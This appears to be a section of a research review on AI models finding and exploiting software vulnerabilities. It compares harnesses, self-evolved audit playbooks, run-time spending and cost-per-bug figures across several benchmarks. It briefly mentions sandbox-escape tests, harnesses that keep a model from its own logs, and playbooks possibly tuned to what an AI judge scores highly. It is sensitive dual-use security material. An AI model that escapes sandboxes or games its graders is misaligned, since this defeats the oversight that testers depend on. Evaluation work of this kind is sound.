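Galea Curmi and Wilde repeated the main test on 21 files of C and C++ code, each with one known flaw. The map raised Composer's score from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5's from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1's from 8 to 10 and Gemma's from 4 to 5. All four gains are small enough to be chance and much smaller than the differences between the models. On Conduit, Gemma with the map found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt. Composer, which started close to GPT-5.5, overtook it when both had A1.

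### Playbooks that the models write for themselves

Wang and colleagues produced their long playbooks with EvoHunt, a system that starts with an empty playbook and improves it by trial and error. An agent audits a batch of programs with known vulnerabilities, without seeing the answers. An evaluator compares the agent's findings with the official advisories and writes a report on what went wrong. A third agent then edits the playbook, with instructions to draw general lessons and leave out the details of particular programs. On the next batch, EvoHunt runs the old and new versions side by side and keeps the better one. The model and the harness stay the same throughout.

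Wang and colleagues did this once with GPT-5.4 in Codex and once with GLM-5.1 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Each playbook went through 38 accepted revisions on 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025. They then tested the finished playbooks on 371 advisories from January to April 2026. To get credit, the model had to identify the same component and underlying mistake as the advisory. A working exploit had to demonstrate the full harm, such as reading restricted data.

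They also gave both playbooks to two smaller Qwen models, with a short supplement on where each model tended to stray from the procedure.

| Model | Playbook | Target flaws found, of 371 | Found with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's | 19 | 17 |
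| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's | 17 | 7 |

With its own playbook, GPT-5.4's rate of working exploits rose from 1.1% to 6.2%. With GLM-5.1's playbook, Qwen3.6-27B went from finding 2.4% of the target flaws to 6.5%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 1.1% to 4.6%. Qwen3.6-27B then found about as many target flaws as GPT-5.4 did with its own playbook, though it exploited fewer. This is good evidence that one model can pass some auditing skill to another as plain text. But large models wrote the playbooks, and GLM-5.1 without one still found more of the target flaws than either Qwen model did with one.

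The two playbooks suit different models. Under GPT-5.4's playbook, the model concentrates on three to six parts of the program, decides which to drop and reports only what it can prove. GLM-5.1's playbook has over thirty instructions to list everything or keep auditing, and it requires a check of each entry point. Wang and colleagues think the weaker models did better with GLM-5.1's playbook because it spells out decisions that GPT-5.4's leaves to the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has only 3 billion active parameters, found 13 more target flaws with GLM-5.1's playbook and 3 more with GPT-5.4's.

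### Why did a strong model gain from a playbook but not from a map?

Without a playbook, GPT-5.4 scored very low. It found fewer target flaws than Qwen3.6-27B, but that result is a poor measure of its programming skill. Only 34 of its 317 findings met the benchmark's standard for a serious flaw, compared with 120 of 442 with the playbook. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 mainly learned how to judge and prove its findings, and less about where to look. They also checked samples of the qualifying reports that didn't match a target, and false alarms fell from 29% of 17 reports without the playbook to none of 25 with it.

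GPT-5.5 already had some of this help in the Conduit experiment, even with A0, because DeepSec made it re-examine its findings and it didn't have to prove them. The scoring was also more forgiving in Conduit, where models got credit for any real flaw, including moderate ones, than in EvoHunt, where they had to find one particular serious flaw in each program. A strong model may not need a map of the code but may still benefit from clear rules about what to look for and when the job is finished.

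If that is right, a much shorter playbook might have achieved some of the same gain. Wang and colleagues compared their playbooks with empty ones, but not with a page of good advice from a human auditor. They also included OpenAI's commercial scanner, Codex Security, which found 34 of the target flaws and exploited 13. It found more of the flaws than GPT-5.4 did with its evolved playbook, but it reported 1,601 findings, compared with GPT-5.4's 442.

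GPT-5.4 scored every model's findings, which may have slightly favoured its own. A playbook refined with feedback from a similar evaluator could also be partly tuned to what such a judge scores highly. This matters less for the working exploits, since the judge had to run them.

Higher spending may also have contributed. The cost chart appears to show GPT-5.4's cheapest case rising from about $0.07 to $0.20 with the playbook, and its most expensive from $13.50 to $19.60. Producing both playbooks cost about $1,400 in subscriptions, a small sum for a company that will use them many times.

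Each playbook came from a single training run, so another run could produce a better or worse one. GLM-5.1's own rise from 36 to 42 target flaws is small enough to be chance, although its rise from 18 to 31 exploits is more convincing. In roughly 2% to 7% of cases, a model found the target flaw without a playbook but missed it with one, probably because the playbook had directed it elsewhere.

### Swapping the whole harness

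Other researchers have run the same model in different complete harnesses. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model must find a flaw in a large C or C++ program, write an input that crashes it and repair the code without breaking anything. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the 615 tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

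Their analysis of the logs suggests why OpenHands scored lower. It often loaded entire files when the model needed only a small section, which quickly used up the model's working memory and budget. Claude Code searched for relevant passages and kept a to-do list, which helped it avoid rereading. OpenHands's lower score is therefore partly a matter of resources, because its poor design meant it could do less searching for each dollar spent.

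With Claude Code as the harness, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 raised the score from 10.6% to 19.2%. So under the $10 limit, a better model and a better harness each roughly doubled the score. But Opus 4.5 costs more per token, and more than half of its runs hit the limit. Without the limit, it scored 34.1%. Sonnet 4.5's score barely rose between $5 and $10, so removing the limit would probably have helped it much less.

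Newer models made an even bigger difference. Shi, Rheem and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 920 tasks, where GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 65.9%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 20.7% in Codex on the original tasks. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but that change is unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the harness made a much larger difference in *SWE-Test*. They gave models the source code of real C and C++ programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in the code. Vulnerability work involves this skill because an auditor often has to work out which input will reach a suspicious line. In the main version, the model could use a checker that reports how close its latest input came to reaching the branch. The table shows the share of 60 tasks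 each model passed.

| Model | Claude Code | Model vendor's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | Not tested | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 35.0% | Not tested | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | Not tested | 1.7% |

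In Claude Code, the best and worst of the seven models scored about 32 percentage points apart. Moving a model from Claude Code to Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness, lowered its score by 14 to 32 points, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. The harness also changed the models' ranking, as GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro in Claude Code but did only half as well in Terminus 2.

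Kimi K2.6 typically made about 240 tool calls per task in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in its vendor's harness, and still passed fewer tasks, so the low scores in Terminus 2 don't come from too few tool calls. Each model had only one attempt per task, and some combinations of model and harness had fewer than 60 valid results, but chance can't account for a gap as wide as the one between 35.0% and 3.7%.

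These results show how much a poor harness can hurt. AISLE makes a different claim, that a specialised system adds a lot to a model that already has a good general one. Qwen3.7-Max's range of scores, from 0% to 30%, doesn't test that claim, because nobody who had tried both harnesses would choose the one that scored 0%. Neither benchmark includes Mythos Preview or its successors, so the gap between models in SWE-Test is also smaller than the gap between frontier and small models.

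Large ratios can also come from a difference of only a few tasks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on a mobile programming benchmark, where it solved 1 of 50 tasks (2%) in OpenCode and 6 (12%) in the Cursor editor.

### Do better models need less of a harness?

If a model can already plan a long search, keep notes and check its own work, a harness that does these things for it should add less. On this view, harnesses make up for temporary weaknesses, and each new generation of models can do some of what harnesses used to do. Anthropic's one-paragraph playbook for Mythos Preview fits this view, as does the shrinking benefit of the code map in the Conduit experiment.

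SWE-Test gives further support. Shi, Lin and colleagues also ran the tasks without the checker, so a model had to work out the right input by reading the code. For the seven models in Claude Code, the checker raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 both rose from 8.3% to 35.0%, and GLM-5.1 from 1.7% to 23.3%. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model, gained least, rising from 50.0% to 55.0%, apparently because it could already work out from the code much of what the others needed the checker for.

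In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) study penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Over several years of this research, they saw complex harnesses give way to simpler ones with stronger models. Their own harness, Cochise, has only 630 lines of code. A planner keeps a running list of tasks and hands them one at a time to an executor, which issues the commands and reports back.

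Happe and Cito tested a small harness on a simulated company network with three Windows domains, which are groups of computers under common administration. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in 3 of 5 runs. Opus 4.7 compromised more than twice as many accounts per hour, but each account cost $0.74, compared with $0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash. A small harness can therefore be enough for a network of this difficulty. A larger one might still add something, since Happe and Cito didn't run the same two models in one.

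Happe and Cito's pilot tests also suggest that some structure still helped. With mini-SWE-agent, which has no way of managing a long operation, a model broke into the network but didn't go on to mount a multi-stage attack. They caution that this was one model in one harness at one time, and they expect tasks to need less scaffolding in the future.

They nevertheless defend specialised harnesses for four reasons. Organisations that want privacy or independence from foreign suppliers often use smaller models, which still benefit from more support. A harness can divide the work into labelled steps that people can analyse afterwards. It can also block dangerous actions and keep the model away from its own logs. Finally, it lets researchers compare models from different vendors under the same conditions.

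These are good reasons to build harnesses, but only the first is about making a model more capable, and it applies to small models. Happe and Cito therefore largely accept the absorption argument for frontier models on tasks of today's difficulty.

The evidence from GPT-5.4 points the other way. It was a flagship model, and its rate of working exploits still rose almost sixfold with a playbook. GPT-5.5 also did better on ExploitBench in Codex than in the benchmark's simple harness. A stronger model may make an old harness obsolete but still need a new one. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, XBOW had to write new prompts for Opus 4.7 before its security work benefited from the model's improvements.

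Absorption would also complicate AISLE's argument. If harnesses help weaker models most, a good system narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models, as AISLE says. But the system's advantage would then shrink whenever AISLE switched to a better model, and the model would matter more over time.

### When a model has learned to use one harness

A developer can train a model inside a particular harness, using that harness's tools, instructions and ways of reporting errors during reinforcement learning. The model may become so adapted to that harness that it performs worse in others, an effect known as co-adaptation.

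Outside cybersecurity, *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned general agent tasks in a harness called ZeroClaw. Most of its improvement did not carry over to two other harnesses. Its score rose by 13.5 percentage points in ZeroClaw, from 32.5% to 46.0%, but by only 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, where it had not practised.

Testing in a supposedly neutral harness can even reverse the conclusion about whether a training method works. *CoTrace* (2026) describes models that developers improved together with their harness and then tested on repairing real software. In mini-SWE-agent, a version trained on worked examples solved 24.7% of the tasks, compared with 34.7% for the original model. In the harness developed alongside it, the trained version solved 35.0%. Much of the difference came from a drop, from 155 to 64, in the number of runs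 that ended without the model submitting a repair.

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that teaching a weaker model to imitate an expert's complete solutions could disrupt its use of a harness already tuned to it. Correcting the model only where it went wrong avoided this problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make their own coding harnesses, so co-adaptation between model and harness could affect many of the comparisons in this field. It could explain why GPT-5.5 did better in Codex on ExploitBench, although Codex might simply be a better harness. In SWE-Test, Qwen3.7-Max passed only 1.7% of tasks in Codex, compared with 30.0% in Claude Code. Codex therefore doesn't suit every model, which makes a special fit with OpenAI's models more plausible. But the tasks in SWE-Test and ExploitBench are too different for this result to show which explanation is right.

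A vendor's own harness isn't always the best choice, however. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max did better in their vendors' harnesses than in Terminus 2, as co-adaptation predicts. But they did about twice as well in Anthropic's Claude Code as in their vendors' harnesses. Either Claude Code's general advantages outweighed the benefit of familiarity, or these models had also learned to work in harnesses like it.

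Some harness improvements carry over from one model to another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that an automatic process refined using only GPT-5.4. Without further changes, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *AutoSaddler* (2026) used Opus 4.6 to improve a harness for general assistant tasks, and the improved harness raised the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points. These gains are modest, but like the borrowed playbooks in EvoHunt, they show that a harness can contain good practice that isn't specific to one model.

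Developers can also train a model in several harnesses to make it less dependent on any one of them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training in a single harness may tie a model's strategies to it, so the company uses many small harnesses, including some for cyber tasks. The second half of the *OpenForgeRL* experiment supports this approach. When the Qwen model was trained in all three harnesses, it scored 32.5% in Codex instead of 16.8%, and did slightly better in ZeroClaw. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model in several related harnesses and found that the gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, though the model still scored lower there than in its main training harness.

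There may therefore be no single harness that is fair to every model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested general agents and found that the ranking of harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. Testing every model in the same harness may understate the ability of a model trained in another one, while testing each model in its vendor's harness mixes the model's effect with the harness's. Co-adaptation is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench, because it ran in the same simple harness as the other models, not in Claude Code. If that harness put it at a disadvantage, its true lead over models without that disadvantage would be larger.

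## How far can more spending at run time close the gap?

Some harness improvements also raised costs. The engineered prompt, for example, made GLM-5.1's runs on Conduit five times as expensive. A team with a weaker model might therefore skip the engineering and spend more on runs instead. It can make each run longer, which gives the model time to finish a long task and recover from mistakes, or it can start more runs, which gives the model more chances to have the right idea.

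### Longer runs

Evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of tokens or turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on tests in which AISI and Irregular raised these limits for a selection of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier part of a run so that the run could continue. Both organisations tested models from November 2025 and earlier.

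Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. But the old and new models used the same type of harness, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

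*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses AISI's results in more detail, covering ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts at each. (If the earlier selection was about as large, 8% of it is only about six tasks.) All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in token budget was enough to count. The newer models solved harder tasks, succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, and used fewer tokens.

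Longer runs can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one that has a small budget, but when both have large budgets the gap usually widens. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress after a few steps, well before its 100 million tokens ran out. A later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested also levelled off, but near the end of the attack. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed in the same way in ExploitGym's six-hour runs.

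AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some individual tasks, roughly 10% to 30% depending on the test suite.

### What a capped score measures

A model that fails under a tight token limit may lack the skill or may have run out of tokens, and its score is the same either way. This matters most for long tasks, because a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI finds that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", for example, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

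Using more tokens at run time greatly raises the headline figures. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it.

A score measured under a token cap shows how well a model does at only one budget. Two models can score about the same at 2.5 million tokens and very differently at 50 million, so a single score can't show which would keep improving with more tokens.

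More spending also helps with some kinds of security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending. It found no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where the model investigates security incidents as a defender would. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, the model was told whether its answer was right and could keep trying if it wasn't. Someone auditing a real codebase rarely gets such clear feedback.

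### More runs

Suppose each run has a probability p of finding a particular bug, and the runs are independent. All n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a run costs c, the expected spending on runs for each success is:

expected run cost per find = c / p

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how these formulas work. Its thousand runs cost about $20 each. If one run in 1,000 finds the famous bug, then p = 0.001 and the expected cost of finding it is $20 / 0.001 = $20,000. The $50 figure for the successful run is 400 times lower because it leaves out the cost of the other runs.

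If p is 0.001, spending another $20,000 on 1,000 runs would give only a 63% chance of finding the bug again, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs and $60,000. One success is also too little to estimate p well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000.

But Carlini and colleagues report that the same search produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, the average cost was $500 per finding. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and about $10,000, and also found several important flaws. The average cost per finding is more useful to a defender who wants to fix everything, while someone who needs one specific kind of flaw has to consider the cost of finding that kind.

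The formulas also assume that every run has the same chance of success, which wasn't true here because the copies of the model started on different files. Most runs had almost no chance of finding this bug, and a few had a much better chance. Good system design can therefore save money. If a ranking step rules out nine-tenths of the files without excluding the one with the bug, the expected cost falls by 90%.

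### When to stop one run and start another

A fixed budget can go on one long run or several short ones. Suppose a run succeeds 20% of the time, and doubling its length raises this to 25%. The longer run costs twice as much, so the cost per success rises by 60%. Two separate runs of the original length would cost the same as the long one and give a 36% chance of at least one success. But if the task needs 30 million tokens, as "The Last Ones" did, 10-million-token runs will fail no matter how many there are.

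McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The closest to cyber work is TerminalBench, a set of technical command-line tasks. One run of 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten runs of 1 million tokens each solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if at least one run succeeded. With a total budget below about 5 million tokens, however, one long run did better than ten short ones. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar reversal across four other agent systems and benchmarks, where extending a session worked better at first and starting a new one worked better later.

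Irregular suggests choosing the token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In its own and AISI's tests, cost per success was high for very short runs because they rarely succeeded. It fell as the limit increased, then rose once the extra tokens went mostly to runs that had already gone wrong. A full 50-million-token run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so total cost on these tasks depended mainly on the number of runs.

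### The cost of checking

So far the formulas have assumed that someone recognises a success for free. In practice, a run also produces false reports that somebody has to check. If each run produces f false reports on average and each takes r to check, then:

expected cost per confirmed bug = (c + f·r) / p

Checking the real report costs another r, which the formula leaves out because it is the same for every model.

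The table compares an expensive model with one that costs a hundredth as much per run. The numbers are invented. Human review costs $25 per report (15 minutes at $100 an hour), and an automatic check costs 10 cents.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run (c) | $20 | $0.20 |
| Chance of finding a real bug (p) | 10% | 2% |
| False reports per run (f) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost per bug, runs only | $200 | $10 |
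| Cost per bug, with human review | $250 | $635 |
| Cost per bug, with automatic check | $200 | $12.50 |

Counting only run costs, the cheap model costs far less than the expensive one. With human review included, it costs two and a half times as much, because it produces 25 false reports for every real bug, compared with two for the expensive model. The two models cost the same when checking a report costs about $8, or five minutes of a reviewer's time. Checking reports automatically restores almost all of the cheap model's cost advantage.

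Real figures from the Conduit study show the same effect on a smaller scale. The run cost per confirmed flaw ranged from 1 cent to $2.90, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was an eighth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Luna had a higher false-report rate. Adding $25 to check each false report brings the cost per confirmed flaw to about $3.07 for Luna and $2.44 for Sol. Checking each real flaw would add another $25 for either model, so the choice between them would hardly affect the total cost.

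### Can many cheap searchers beat one expensive one?

Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" using cheap models will find more bugs than one brilliant one. On run costs alone, the formula can support him even when the cheap model is much less likely to find a bug in each run. A model that costs a hundredth as much per run finds bugs more cheaply whenever its chance of finding one per run is more than a hundredth of the expensive model's.

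The argument fails for any bug that the cheap model has no chance of finding, because p stays at zero however many runs there are. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs. In each run, a cheap model has a 5% chance of finding each of 60 easier bugs and no chance of finding the other 40. An expensive model costs 100 times as much per run, and has a 20% chance of finding each easier bug and a 2% chance of finding each harder one. One expensive run finds about 13 bugs, while 100 cheap runs find almost all of the 60 easier ones for the same price. With 100 times that budget, the expensive model finds about 95 bugs, while the cheap model still finds only 60.

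If there are bugs the cheap model can't find however many times it is run, Fort's comparison therefore holds only for small budgets. It also compares many runs of a cheap model with a single run of a stronger one, although Anthropic ran its model a thousand times on OpenBSD. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on each model's search.

The best data on run-time spending come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven models 12 core Windows components without source code or hints about where any flaws were. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens per component. To get credit, it had to supply a program that crashed Windows when the researchers' software ran it on fresh virtual machines. An AI judge checked the model's explanation and removed duplicates.

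| Model | Bugs found | Found in last third of budget | Share of reports that were new, valid bugs | Total cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 | 5 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
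| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, had the lowest cost per bug, less than a third of Sol's. Its bugs weren't trivial, since Kim and colleagues value the 19 it found at $68,000 using Microsoft's bounty rates. That is more than the value of the 25 found by Grok 4.7, which cost 20 times as much to run. DeepSeek is the best choice for a buyer with $200 and a way of testing crashes automatically.

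But the average cost per bug doesn't predict the cost of the next one. DeepSeek found 10 bugs in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last. Sol found 51, 22 and 43. If each third cost about the same, bugs in the last third cost roughly $35 each with either model, but DeepSeek was finding fewer and fewer while Sol was still finding many.

Running DeepSeek again from the start might work better than extending its runs. Sol's search costs as much as about 20 repeats of DeepSeek's, and each repeat would need to add about five new bugs for DeepSeek to match Sol's total. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component in this comparison, so we don't know whether repeats would add that many.

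The search records give some evidence about whether the models looked in the right places. The bugs that the seven models found came from 154 functions. GLM-5.3 opened 113 of them but reported bugs in only 13, while Opus 5 opened 90 and reported bugs in 52. Across all the searches, the number of functions a model opened had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found. Opening a function doesn't mean that the model studied it closely, but GLM-5.3 often opened the right code and missed the flaw, so its main problem clearly wasn't a lack of coverage.

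There are reasons not to read too much into the exact ranking. Three components that read disk images account for 75% of the bugs, so success on those largely decides the order. Sol was also the judge, and it ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, as did DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But people reviewed the judge's verdicts and corrected only 10 of 334, and the crash tests didn't depend on those verdicts, so judging bias is unlikely to explain a lead of 116 to 19.

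The Conduit results are much more favourable to Fort. Cheap models found as many flaws there as expensive ones, and different models found different flaws. Even so, 48 scans missed 65 defects, including ordinary bugs, that Galea Curmi and Wilde had confirmed. Broad, repeated searching makes sense for code like this, which has many flaws that a cheap model can recognise. In *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, AISLE adds OpenSSL to the projects where it says it found flaws after a Mythos scan, so even a very capable model may miss bugs that others can find.

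Exploit building is the least favourable case for cheap models, because their chance of success per attempt, p, may be zero. Most models never escaped the sandbox on ExploitBench, although three attempts per flaw are too few to rule out that they eventually would.

### Crash detectors, reviewers and maintainers

Crash detectors are the cheapest way to check a report. Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent it from Opus 4.6's search of Firefox, and Carlini and colleagues credit this result to AddressSanitizer, a crash detector. Checking reports this way can make r small, but it works only for flaws that cause a memory error. It would miss the rule bypasses in Conduit, which leave the program running normally.

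Automatic checks can also reject real bugs, which lowers p. Kim and colleagues' software rejected 16 of Kimi K3's 32 reports, 10 of them because the test program took too long to build. Across all the models, about a quarter of the bugs it accepted failed to cause a crash in at least one of four tests, so a single test would have missed some of them.

A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is or whether the developers will fix it. By the time of the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's professional reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. Yet developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. There were too few people to check and fix the flaws, so extra runs would only have added to the backlog. Anthropic says it may eventually have to relax its review requirements.

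Maintainers' patience is limited too. Fort says that a flood of bad reports ended curl's bug bounty programme, which paid people for finding flaws. AISLE's analyser, by contrast, now checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl before release. Maintainers probably read a report sooner if its sender has a good reputation, which no amount of compute can directly provide. But reviewers and maintainers can't be the reason Mythos Preview built more exploits than other models on ExploitBench, because software did all the checking there.

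Analysis tools have a more direct effect on what a model finds. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues took away Sol's disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into something readable. With 2 million tokens per component, Sol's total fell from an average of 70 bugs to 23. DeepSeek, with the disassembler, had found 17 after the same number of tokens.

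## Within the model, what comes from size and what from training?

GPT-6 Sol still led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash even without its disassembler, so at least part of its lead probably comes from the model itself. Sol may be larger and have had more training compute, or OpenAI may have trained it better. Greater scale or better training could also explain Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits.

### The argument for scale

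If general ability rises with training compute, and hacking skill rises with general ability, the company with the largest training run should end up with the best cyber model, whether or not it set out to build one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute.

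Mythos Preview fits the second claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes large gains in software engineering, reasoning, computer use and research assistance as well as in security. Anthropic tracks general ability with an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, and it later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend. The trend rises by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Epoch AI made a similar index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The jump in cyber skill may therefore be no bigger than the jump in general ability, though the comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks and trend lines.

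*CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests what models know about the material in professional security certifications, also provides some direct evidence on size. Among open-weight models, the larger ones generally score higher, and Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is near the top. But knowing exam material is very different from being able to find a flaw, and size doesn't fully determine scores even on this test. Qwen3 14B scores about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 29 times as many parameters.

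The scale argument also explains how a model could become good at security without specific training in it. Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what a program holds in memory and plan many steps ahead. A model that gets better at programming and reasoning gets better at all three.

### What "general improvements" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for security. That describes Anthropic's aims, not everything in the training data. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* turns this into the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. That doesn't follow, because any large collection of code and web pages contains bug reports, security patches and accounts of past attacks.

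Reinforcement learning on code may be even closer to security work. When the task is to repair a program that crashes, the model earns its reward partly by working out which input causes the crash, and many exploits start from the same discovery. A developer could honestly call this general programming practice, although it also teaches a security skill.

Anthropic says it trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then did "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It doesn't say how much any of these, or the model's size, contributed to the "general improvements".

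The system card reports that Anthropic's index of general ability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but doesn't disclose the details. This suggests that the gains came at least partly from better techniques, rather than just a bigger training run.

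But Anthropic was asking whether its own AI models had sped up its research, not how to divide the credit between ideas and compute. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the models hadn't. Ideas and compute also overlap, since a research advance can make a larger training run worthwhile.

### What the companies disclose

The system card's training section gives no parameter count or training compute figure, and *CyberCertBench* notes that the sizes of the best closed models aren't public. Outsiders therefore can't plot cyber skill against size for the top-ranked models.

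With open-weight models, anyone can look up the size, but size is only part of training compute. The usual estimate for pre-training is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the active ones, in a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of training tokens. A small model can take as much compute to train as a much larger one. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as training one with 300 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Developers often don't say how many tokens they used, so Mertens and colleagues had to collect the counts by hand from model pages and papers. The formula also leaves out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate millions of attempts.

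Some people estimate a model's size from its price. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens when Opus 4.6 cost $25, but that doesn't show that Mythos Preview is about five times as large, because price also reflects the seller's profit margin, the shortage of chips and the efficiency of the hardware. In a mixture-of-experts model, the computation for each token depends on the active parameters, so price may be a poor guide to the total number. Few of Mythos Preview's first users paid the list price, since Anthropic gave its partners $100 million in credits.

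The Conduit study has an even clearer example of why price is a poor guide to a model's size. When Galea Curmi and Wilde tested GLM-5.3-Flash, its developer was offering it free under the name Ox Alpha. The developer later started charging for it, which didn't change its size.

### How much of general progress comes from compute?

Mertens and colleagues separate compute from technique with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For a model whose score is y, after an adjustment for guessing, they estimate:

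ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures the effect of techniques that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures the effect of a company's own methods. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 69%.

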